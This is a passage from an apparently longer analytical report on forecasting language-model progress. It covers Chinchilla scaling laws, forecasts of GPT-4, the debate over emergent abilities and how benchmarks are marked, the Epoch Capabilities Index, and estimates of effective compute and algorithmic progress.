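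Altman had rejected the 100-trillion-parameter figure at an online meetup in September 2021, within weeks of the Wired interview. The Decoder's *OpenAI* reported that he did not expect a model of that size for a long time and that OpenAI was not aiming for one with GPT-4. The report relied on an attendee's notes, which the attendee removed at Altman's request, and no recording exists. Romero published a correction in April 2022 that reached twice as many readers as the original article, but the claim continued to spread.

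ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave the circles a much larger audience. Two versions on Twitter together had 5 million views when Romero wrote his essay. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* reproduces a tweet from 11 January 2023 comparing GPT-3's 175 billion parameters with GPT-4's supposed 100 trillion, with the promise that the new model would make ChatGPT "look like a toy". Futurism reported that Altman called the claim "complete bullshit" in an interview with StrictlyVC later that month. Fortune (2023) also quoted him as saying that "people are begging to be disappointed and they will be", because they expected a machine with general human-level intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, posted a parody of the circles on 20 January.

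OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's size. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reported that the model had more than 1 trillion parameters and used only some of them for each token. Thompson (2023), in *GPT-4*, put the total at 1.76 trillion, but also cited a figure of 1 trillion from the news site Semafor, which had spoken to eight people familiar with OpenAI's history. If the true size is between those two figures, the viral claim was too high by a factor of 57 to 100, or 1.8 to 2 orders of magnitude.

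In the March 2023 podcast, Altman compared interest in parameter counts to the "gigahertz race" of the 1990s and 2000s, when computer makers competed on processor speed. He said few people now know their phone's clock speed because they care about what the phone can do. A month later, Meyer (2023) quoted him as saying that "we're at the end of the era" of giant models and that OpenAI would improve them in other ways. Both remarks were about model size, and training compute kept growing.

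### How Chinchilla divided a compute budget

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind asked how to split a fixed amount of compute between parameters and tokens to get the lowest loss. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the answer in three ways.

One method was to train models of each size for four lengths of time, the longest 16 times the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, the team found the run with the lowest loss and noted the model's size and the number of tokens it had processed. The best number of parameters and the best number of tokens both grew as C^0.50, where C is training compute.

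They also fixed nine compute budgets, from 6e18 to 3e21 FLOP, and varied the model size within each, so larger models trained on fewer tokens. At each budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size and higher for models that were too small or had seen too little text. The best model size grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.49, and the best number of training tokens in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.51.

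Finally, they fitted a single formula to the final losses from both sets of runs:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which Kaplan's formula did not include. The second term is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With those values, the formula splits the losses of Gopher and Chinchilla into these three terms.

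| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for finite parameters | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's data penalty is almost five times its parameter penalty, so it was trained on too little text for its number of parameters. Cutting the parameters to a quarter adds 0.031 to the loss, but using the freed compute to train on more tokens lowers the loss by 0.088.

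The same reasoning gives the best split for any budget. If compute is fixed, a developer who adds 1% to the parameters must give up about 1% of the tokens. The parameter penalty then falls by about α percent of itself, and the data penalty rises by about β percent of itself. The split is best when the two changes cancel out:

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

Because α and β are similar, the two penalties shrink at similar rates, and parameters and tokens have to grow at almost the same rate to keep the penalties balanced. This method gave exponents of 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens. Its estimates of the ideal model size were smaller than those of the other two methods, at 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget.

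The formula's constants are less certain than the general finding. Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the formula to the data and got an irreducible loss of about 1.82 instead of 1.69. Their version still predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla than for Gopher, but by a smaller margin.

Kaplan's team had reached a different answer partly because of the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's team used one schedule for all their models and measured losses partway through, before the learning rate had come down. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss. The method therefore made short training look worse than it was, which Hoffmann and colleagues argue contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller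 than Hoffmann's, many with under 100 million parameters, and the relation between compute and the best model size bends slightly at larger scales.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their extrapolation by training Chinchilla with Gopher's compute budget, which they give as 5.76e23 FLOP. That was 2.3 orders of magnitude above the largest of their nine budgets, 3e21 FLOP. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, more than seven percentage points above Gopher. It also outperformed Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tasks, although that model had over seven times as many parameters and used about 1.5 times as much compute. One large comparison can't establish the exact exponents, but it shows that developers wasted much of the compute they used to train the largest models of 2021.

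Chinchilla also needed a quarter of Gopher's compute to generate the same answer, because it had a quarter of the parameters.

### What a hundredfold increase in compute buys

If parameters and tokens both grow as the square root of compute, 100 times as much compute means 10 times as many parameters and 10 times as many tokens. The less even split from the fitted formula gives 8 times as many parameters and 12 times as many tokens. A developer following Kaplan's advice with the same increase in compute would have made the model about 30 times as large and trained it on about 3 times as many tokens.

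For forecasters, this meant that each order of magnitude in parameters now corresponded to two orders of magnitude in compute. A model trained with 100 times Chinchilla's compute would have 700 billion parameters and use 14 trillion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.81 for this model, down from 1.94 for Chinchilla. That cuts the total loss by only 6%, but halves the part that training can remove.

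The same arithmetic shows how little the figure of 100 trillion parameters said about compute. That many parameters is 571 times GPT-3's count, and the compute needed to train them depends on the amount of data:

| Assumption about training data | Training compute (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 billion tokens, as for GPT-3 | 1.8e26 | 2.8 |
| Data grows on Kaplan's advice | 1.7e27 | 3.7 |
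| 20 tokens per parameter, as for Chinchilla | 1.2e30 | 6.6 |

Training a model with 100 trillion parameters at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would have taken over 50,000 times the compute that Epoch AI estimates for the real GPT-4. It would also have required 2,000 trillion tokens of text, which would have been as hard to find as the compute.

### Outside forecasts of GPT-4

Altman's remarks at the 2021 meetup were in effect the first informed forecast. According to The Decoder, he said that GPT-4 would not be much larger than GPT-3 but would use significantly more compute, and that most of the progress would come from better data, algorithms and fine-tuning. He also said the model would handle longer inputs and work only with text. He was right about compute and input length, but the finished model also accepted images.

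Whether Altman was right about GPT-4's size depends on whether one counts all its parameters or only those used for each token. If outside reports are correct, GPT-4 had 6 to 10 times as many total parameters as GPT-3. Thompson estimates that it trained on 16 trillion tokens, possibly including repeats. Dividing Epoch AI's compute estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP by 6 × 16 trillion gives about 220 billion parameters used for each token, not far above GPT-3's 175 billion. Both inputs are guesses, so the calculation shows only that Altman's remark is compatible with the reports of a trillion parameters.

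In the forum discussion *GPT-3 not being trained on even one pass of its training dataset*, some readers of the meetup notes expected a model of GPT-3's size trained for much longer. Another asked whether Altman had said so or people had inferred it from "much more compute" and "not much bigger". The inference is reasonable for a dense model, where using more compute with the same number of parameters means training on more tokens, but it fails for a mixture-of-experts model, which can add parameters without using more of them on each token.

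Stephen McAleese published a much more detailed forecast in February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, and scored it himself afterwards. He estimated GPT-4's training compute from assumptions about its hardware and training time, and used scaling laws to convert that into a loss. He then predicted its MMLU score from a straight-line relation between the losses and MMLU scores of earlier models. Finnveden had also gone from compute to loss to test results in 2020.

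| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Around the middle of 2023 | 14 March 2023 |
| Training compute | 5.63e24 FLOP | 2.1e25 FLOP (Epoch AI's estimate) |
| Number of chips | 2,000 to 15,000 | Probably 15,000 or more (unconfirmed) |
| Training time | 1 to 6 months | About 4 to 7 months (inferred) |
| Parameters | About 175 billion, dense | Over 1 trillion, sparse (unconfirmed) |
| Input | Text | Text and images |
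| Longest input | 8,192 tokens | 8,192 or 32,768 tokens, depending on the version |
| MMLU score | 79.4% | 86.4% |

McAleese had expected a release around mid-2023 partly because the forecasting site Metaculus gave even odds that GPT-4 would be out by May.

McAleese considered his MMLU forecast of 79.4% fairly accurate because it was only 8% below GPT-4's actual score of 86.4%, in relative terms. A reader objected that error rates are a better measure when scores approach 100%. McAleese had predicted an error rate of 20.6%, about one and a half times GPT-4's actual rate of 13.6%. The objection is sound, but the forecast was still informative. It predicted most of GPT-4's very large improvement over GPT-3, which had scored 43.9%, and it was above the previous record of 75.2%.

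The low compute estimate seems to explain most of the miss. His 5.63e24 FLOP was too low by a factor of 3.7, or 0.57 orders of magnitude. For a well-balanced model, Chinchilla's formula gives a loss of about 1.87 with that budget, the value he used, and about 1.83 with 2.1e25 FLOP. A straight line through GPT-3's score and his forecast rises by about 2.6 percentage points for each 0.01 reduction in loss, so correcting the compute would have raised the forecast to about 88%, slightly above the real score. This check is rough, since a line that steep soon passes 100%, but it suggests that his rule for turning compute into scores was better than his guess about OpenAI's hardware.

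The result does not separately test McAleese's loss forecast. In the retrospective, he derived a loss of 1.85 from GPT-4's MMLU score using the same relation as in his forecast, so the two naturally agree. He also compared his forecast with the loss OpenAI had published, about 1.2 bits per word on its own computer code. To convert bits to the natural-logarithm units of Chinchilla's formula, he should have multiplied by 0.69, which gives 0.83, but he divided and got 1.73. Even the correct figure would not have tested the forecast, because code and general text differ in predictability.

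The blogger nostalgebraist made a more pessimistic forecast in *gpt-4 prediction: it won't be very useful*, arguing that abilities appear in an unpredictable order that has little to do with how hard the tasks seem to people. GPT-3 had needed more scale to learn simple arithmetic than to become a skilled translator between many languages, and neither it nor ChatGPT could read Morse code. A forecaster could therefore predict a model's loss without knowing whether the model could do any particular job.

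The forecast of low usefulness turned out to be wrong. Microsoft was already running an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in February 2023, and programmers adopted the model quickly. The argument about unpredictable abilities held up better, and OpenAI's account of GPT-4 supports part of it.

### What OpenAI predicted from smaller runs

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, released with the model in March 2023, did not disclose the model's size, hardware, training compute or data. It did describe two predictions that OpenAI had made from much smaller models trained by the same methods.

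Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from the run, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a collection of internal code that was not in the training data. It fitted a power law of compute plus an irreducible loss to the results of smaller models. The largest of these had used 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, so the prediction extrapolated across four orders of magnitude. By Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's total, that model took about 2e21 FLOP, roughly as much as GPT-2. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the predicted value.

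The other prediction was about HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the tests. The largest model used to fit this prediction was trained with 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI took the negative logarithm of the pass rate on each problem and found that the average over problems fell approximately as a power of compute.

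Under that relation, steady progress can look like a sudden rise. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves the average negative logarithm of the pass rate. A problem with a 10% pass rate has a negative logarithm of 2.30. Halving that to 1.15 raises the pass rate to 32%, and halving it again raises the pass rate to 56%. The pass rate climbs quickly, but a forecaster who plots its negative logarithm sees a regular decline.

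The method covered only part of the benchmark. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit could solve at least once in many attempts. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report plots the result for the third-easiest group, where GPT-4 came close to the prediction. OpenAI wrote that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 fell short of the prediction.

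These are better tests than an outsider could run, because OpenAI knew exactly how much compute it was using and could train small models on the same data with the same methods. But OpenAI also selected and reported the results itself. It published no similar advance predictions of GPT-4's scores on the bar exam or the other professional tests it reported. In the March podcast, Altman called predicting a model before training it "close to" a science, but he also said the improvement over GPT-3.5 had come from hundreds of complicated changes.

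The GPT-4 Technical Report acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was hindsight neglect, one of the tasks from the Inverse Scaling project on which larger models had done worse. The task describes a bet and its outcome, and asks whether the person was right to take it. A bet with good odds is a good decision even if it loses, but as models grew, their answers had increasingly followed the outcome instead of the odds. GPT-4 answered almost every question correctly, although extending the earlier trend would have predicted an even worse result.

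## What a tenfold increase in compute buys on tests (2022 to 2025)

OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller runs, but people choose a model for what it can do, and loss is an indirect guide to that. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and a model learns arithmetic, so the probability it gives to those answers rises from 10% to 99%. Its loss on those tokens falls by 2.29 (the natural logarithm of 9.9), but its average loss over all the text falls by only 0.00002, which is too small to notice on the loss curve.

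Some ways of marking a test can also hide gradual progress. From 2022 onwards, researchers debated whether sudden gains in scores came from the models or from the marking.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* they collected published results in which models did no better than guessing over a wide range of training compute, then did much better than guessing with more compute. The table lists some of their cases and the smallest training run that showed each ability.

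| Ability | Model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers with written working | LaMDA | 8.9e19 |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 2.3e22 |
| Solving maths word problems step by step | LaMDA | 1.3e23 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3, full size | 3.1e23 |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3, full size | 3.1e23 |
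| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions | Gopher | 5.0e23 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 2.5e24 |

The thresholds span more than four orders of magnitude, and they vary between models even on the same task. GPT-3 began to manage three-digit arithmetic at about 2e22 FLOP, but LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, needed about 1e23. Wei and colleagues expected better data to lower these thresholds.

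A forecaster who extended GPT-3's flat results on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, would have wrongly predicted that PaLM would fail too. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance when given a single worked example. OpenAI's researchers suspected GPT-3's design and suggested training a different kind of network of similar size. Google then trained PaLM with the same basic design as GPT-3, and the 540-billion-parameter version clearly beat chance. Training it took less than ten times as much compute as training the 62-billion-parameter version.

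On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the correct answers fell as small models grew, even while their scores stayed near the bottom. They noted that this improvement could not be used to predict the scale at which scores would start to rise.

### How marking can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps came from the choice of metric, meaning the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Their example is an answer with several digits that earns a mark only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and the digits are independent, then

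probability of a correct n-digit answer = p^n

The digits aren't independent, but treating them as if they were reproduces the published curves fairly well. The table shows the calculation for a five-digit answer, assuming for illustration that ten times more compute halves the loss on each digit.

| Training compute | Loss per digit | One digit right | All five digits right | Average number of wrong digits |
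|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
| 10x | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 100x | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 1,000x | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 10,000x | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily from the start, but the share of fully correct answers stays near zero for the first tenfold increase and then climbs quickly. A short test makes the jump look even sharper. The smallest model gets one in 3,000 questions right, so on a test of 1,000 questions it would most likely get none right and appear completely unable to do the task.

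Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by asking four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The same outputs showed smooth improvement with model size when the researchers counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. Every model also scored above chance when they marked whole answers right or wrong but asked many more questions.

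"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also found that two of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics accounted for over 92% of the abilities that an earlier hand-labelled list had marked as emergent. One requires the output to match the correct text exactly. The other gives full marks if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option in a multiple-choice question, and zero otherwise. With four options, a model that gives the right one 26% and splits the rest equally gets full marks, while one that gives it 24% gets zero. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics. In a more direct test on Google's LaMDA models, the sudden gains on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

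### What the change of metric leaves unexplained

Wei and colleagues had already considered the marking of long answers as an explanation for the jumps. They called it incomplete at best, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where the model only picks a category. Using the Brier score partly addresses that objection, but some jumps remain.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues looked for a sudden improvement that would still appear under continuous metrics. They tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. They measured accuracy, the Brier score and the probability given to the correct option. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower is better. A model that gives each of four options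 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25², or 0.75. If smaller models were gradually learning the material, their Brier scores should have fallen while their accuracy was still flat. Instead, all three measures began to improve only once the pretraining loss had dropped below a certain level.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* proposes defining emergence by loss instead of model size. This makes sense because Chinchilla had shown that size alone is a poor guide to performance. A forecaster can use scaling laws to estimate the compute needed to reach a given loss, but still has to know in advance which loss matters for the task.

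Other evidence for real jumps is less relevant to test scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. These measures describe a model's output more than its success at any task.

Quanta Magazine reported that, according to other scientists, the mirage paper had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Part of the disagreement is about what people need from a test. Someone adding up an invoice has no use for a total with four digits out of five correct, so for that person exact matching is the right metric and the jump is real. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is about what a score means for mastery of the task, as well as the mathematics of the metric. Schaeffer and colleagues have the better case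 on arithmetic, but their explanation seems to fall short on MMLU.

### The S-shaped curve

Between the level of random guessing and the maximum score, a plot of scores against the logarithm of compute usually looks like a stretched S. The logistic function gives such a curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A score of 50% has odds of 1 to 1 and log-odds of 0, while 90% has odds of 9 to 1 and log-odds of 2.2. In the simplest version, each order of magnitude of compute adds a fixed amount to x. If it adds 1, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72.

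| Score before | Score after 10x compute | Gain in percentage points | Fall in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 | 2% |
| 10% | 23% | 13 | 15% |
| 50% | 73% | 23 | 46% |
| 90% | 96% | 6 | 61% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 | 63% |

The gain in log-odds is the same in every row, but its effect on the score depends on how well the older model did. If the older model scored 50%, the score rises enough to make the new model look like a breakthrough. If the older model already scored 90%, the new one looks like a minor update, although it makes fewer than half as many mistakes. On a very hard test the score barely rises, which is easy to misread as a sign that more compute doesn't help.

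Smooth improvement along this curve can also look like a jump when there are few models to compare. If the curve is steep enough to add 5.5 to the log-odds per order of magnitude, ten times more compute raises a score from 5% to 93%. The two largest GPT-3 models were about 13 times apart in compute, so the whole rise could have happened between them.

### Predicting scores from compute and from other scores

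David Owen fitted curves of this kind to real models in a study of benchmark predictability for Epoch AI, published in January 2024. Few developers release enough models of different sizes to fit a separate curve to each family, so Owen pooled public models from several developers. Pooling gave him a wide range of compute, but models from different developers vary in ability even when trained with the same number of FLOP, because their data and methods differ. A single curve through all of them treats those differences as noise.

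Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tried to remove that noise in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks, including MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K (school maths problems). They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the variation between models. The first combination, roughly a general average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%.

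Within a model family, the general average rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). Because the lines differed between families, Ruan and colleagues used a logistic curve to predict performance on a new task from the three combinations of scores instead of from compute.

To test the method, they normally fitted it to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4e22 FLOP) and predicted the scores of the other 30. For arithmetic, they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of that because too many of the smaller models could already do it. The four main tasks came from the list of emergent abilities. The table gives typical errors in percentage points, which are the square roots of the mean squared errors on the held-out models.

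| Task | Typical error, predicting from training compute | Typical error, predicting from other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Subtracting 3-digit numbers | 25 | 11 |
| Multiplying 2-digit numbers | 35 | 10 |

The right-hand column supports the view that these abilities follow a smooth curve, which forecasters can estimate from weak models if they have enough of them. The compute column matters more for forecasting the next GPT, but its errors of 25 or 35 points on a scale of 100 leave little idea of whether a model can do the task.

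Averages over many tasks are easier to predict. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, Ruan and colleagues were surprised to find that training compute alone gave reasonable predictions, probably because averaging cancels much of the noise in individual tasks. This agrees with Owen's finding of a fairly smooth relation for overall scores. Restricting the data to one model family does not remove the noise. When the team extrapolated from the Qwen1.5 and OPT families separately, the predictions from each family were accurate on one of two tasks and poor on the other.

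They also published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions were accurate for the emergent tasks but somewhat off for GSM8K without step-by-step prompting. Fixing the formulas in advance makes this a much better test than a fit to old data, though the same researchers did the checking.

Ruan and colleagues also used data from weaker models to predict how the strongest, including GPT-4, would score on AgentBench, which measures how well models carry out tasks over many steps. The predictions were within about 1.5 percentage points, but came out somewhat too low when a larger share of the models was held out. They could include GPT-4 without knowing its compute because they had its scores on the other benchmarks. The method's main limit as a forecasting tool is that it needs these scores, which nobody has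 for a model that doesn't exist yet. In July 2024 they revised the paper to stress that its predictions start from benchmark scores and not from FLOP.

The fitted curves show how much tests differ. Ruan and colleagues expressed each model's ability as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. The last column gives the increase in this compute needed to raise a score from 20% to 80%, a rise of 2.77 in log-odds.

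| Task | Log-odds added by 10x compute (in Llama 2 equivalents) | Orders of magnitude from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBench | 1.00 | 2.8 |
| GSM8K, answer only | 1.09 | 2.5 |
| GSM8K, step by step | 2.04 | 1.4 |
| Unscrambling words | 2.00 | 1.4 |
| Subtracting 3-digit numbers | 5.50 | 0.5 |

The worked example with log-odds of 1 therefore describes AgentBench almost exactly but badly understates the rise for subtraction. The two GSM8K rows use the same questions and models, but asking for intermediate steps nearly doubles the slope, so a score forecast has to specify how people will prompt the model.

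A developer can predict scores better than outsiders can by training a series of small models. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* describes a two-step method for predicting individual task scores from such a series. On the four tasks hardest to predict, the average error was still 6.9 points, and the error tended to grow when the series had fewer models. Developers often train on more text than Chinchilla's ratio recommends, to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run, and this complicates the choice of series. For *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, partly to extend scaling laws to models trained on this extra text.

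On harder tests, *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that, above 1e24 FLOP, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The gain was about 17 points on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Near 50% accuracy, 17 points is about 0.7 in log-odds. Newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 beat older ones trained with the same compute. If larger models also tend to be newer, part of the gain may come from better methods.

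### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single test works across many orders of magnitude, because weak models score near zero on a hard one and strong models score near 100% on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into one scale. Ho and colleagues set out the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and Epoch AI started the index with nearly 40 benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

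expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability, which is its ECI, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A statistical fit estimates all three quantities together from the scores. This is possible because some models took more than one benchmark. If models A and B took an easy benchmark while B and C took a hard one, B's two scores link the benchmarks and allow a comparison of A with C.

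Like Finnveden, Epoch AI first adjusts the scores so that random guessing counts as zero. It also lowers the score that counts as full marks on tests with faulty questions, as its *Included benchmarks* explains. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, had errors in about 40% of its questions, so a score near 60% counts as full marks. Epoch AI uses each model's best result on each benchmark, whatever the settings.

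The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which sets the scale for other models. The effect of a ten-point gain depends on the test. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty on the index, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. As a model goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

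*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that because the index combines so many tests, its values have no meaning outside the index, unlike a measure such as how long a task would take a person. Epoch AI also warns that a specialised model can get a low ECI even if it is very good in its own field.

The fit uses no information about compute or release dates, so any relation between ECI and FLOP must come from the models, not from how the index was built. Ho and colleagues still found that estimated capability rose in a straight line over time. The logarithm of frontier training compute has also risen roughly in a straight line, but any two steadily growing quantities would track each other, so a plot over time can't separate the effect of compute from that of better methods.

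Epoch AI found that after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), the highest ECI rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 among models without such reasoning. If training compute kept growing by 4x to 5x a year, as in the longer trend, the first rate equals 20 to 23 points per order of magnitude and the second 9 to 10. Neither figure measures the effect of compute, and a forecaster who took the faster rate as the return on larger training runs would probably credit compute with gains that came from teaching models to reason and letting them think for longer.

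### Compute figures that come from test scores

Analysts need compute totals for many models to measure the effect of compute directly. These totals are scarce for closed models, which developers don't release for others to run. Epoch AI staff noted in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that the shortage is worst for recent closed models. Analysts therefore infer some of the missing totals from benchmark scores.

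Suppose a curve fitted to open models predicts a score of 50% at 1e24 FLOP and adds 1 to the log-odds per order of magnitude. A closed model scores 88%, a log-odds of 2, so the analyst infers that its developer used 1e26 FLOP. Suppose the developer really used 1e25 FLOP and had better training data. The model would then have scored 15 points above the curve's prediction of 73%, which is evidence that something other than compute raised the score. The analyst misses this evidence because the inferred figure places the model exactly on the curve.

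If an analyst then adds this model to a chart of compute against scores, it will fit perfectly, as will every other model whose compute was inferred from its scores. The more guesses the chart includes, the stronger the relation appears. Checking the inferred total against a different benchmark helps only a little, because most benchmarks rise and fall together. In Ruan and colleagues' data, one general average accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Their "Llama-2-equivalent" compute is also calculated from test scores, but they present it as a measure of capability, not as an estimate of the compute a developer used.

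Compute figures inferred from test scores are still useful for some purposes, such as roughly guessing whether a model is above a legal threshold, but they can't be used as evidence that compute predicts scores. Epoch AI's GPT-4 estimate avoids this circularity because it came from reports about hardware and training time.

Even without circularity, a weak compute estimate can hide a large error. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-4, a Chinese model, took 1.2e25 FLOP to train, based on multiplying a disclosed 10 trillion training tokens by a speculative 200 billion parameters and by 6. That estimate could be off by an order of magnitude in either direction. If a curve adds 1 to the log-odds per order of magnitude and predicts a score of 50% at 1.2e25 FLOP, its prediction ranges from 27% to 73% within that margin, so almost any mid-range score would seem to confirm the curve.

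Denain's trends exclude many of the top performers, including OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI had no compute estimates for them. The trends therefore depend heavily on models whose developers disclosed enough to estimate their compute, and those may not be typical of the closed models that forecasters most want to predict.

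## Effective compute and the counting of orders of magnitude (2023 to 2024)

Training compute, measured in FLOP, explains only part of the difference between a new model and an old one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it does much better on MMLU because OpenAI had better methods and data by then. To measure progress with a single number, forecasters began to convert such improvements into an equivalent amount of extra compute. Many forecasts since 2023 use this larger total, called effective compute, but the converted part is much harder to measure than the FLOP.

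### From better methods to extra compute

Suppose a level of performance took 1e25 FLOP with the methods of 2023 but takes only 2e24 with those of 2025. The newer methods are five times as efficient. A developer who spends the full 1e25 FLOP with the newer methods should get a model as good as one that would have taken 5e25 FLOP in 2023. That larger figure is the model's effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference date

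Physical compute and algorithmic efficiency add when expressed in orders of magnitude, so a fivefold efficiency gain contributes 0.7. The total depends on the reference date. The same model has an effective compute of only 1e25 when measured against 2025 methods.

The idea came from image recognition. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI re-created 15 popular open-source models and found that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the result depends on how hard the chosen target is. Better methods look unimportant if an early model can reach the target with a little more compute, but seem to explain almost everything if the target is so hard that the early model might need an enormous amount. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later fitted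 a statistical model to the accuracy of many image classifiers and estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 25 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses this estimate.

### How Ho and colleagues measured progress in language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the statistical approach to text. They gathered results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. The results measured performance on three long-used collections of text, two of them from Wikipedia. For about 231 models, the team had the loss, publication date, number of parameters and training set size.

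They started from Chinchilla's loss formula and replaced the parameters N and tokens D with effective quantities that grow every year:

N_eff = N × e^(a × t) and D_eff = D × e^(b × t)

Here t is the number of years since the reference date, and a and b are the rates at which better methods get more out of each parameter and each token. If a 2020 model has a lower loss than a 2015 model with the same N and D, the difference is treated as the result of better methods, which raises the fitted value of a or b. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of a and b. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

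The team tried about 90 versions of the formula and checked how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The preferred version gave a doubling time of 8.4 months from better methods alone (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is 2.7x a year, with a range from 1.8x to 6.3x, and is the source of the widely used figure of 3x a year.

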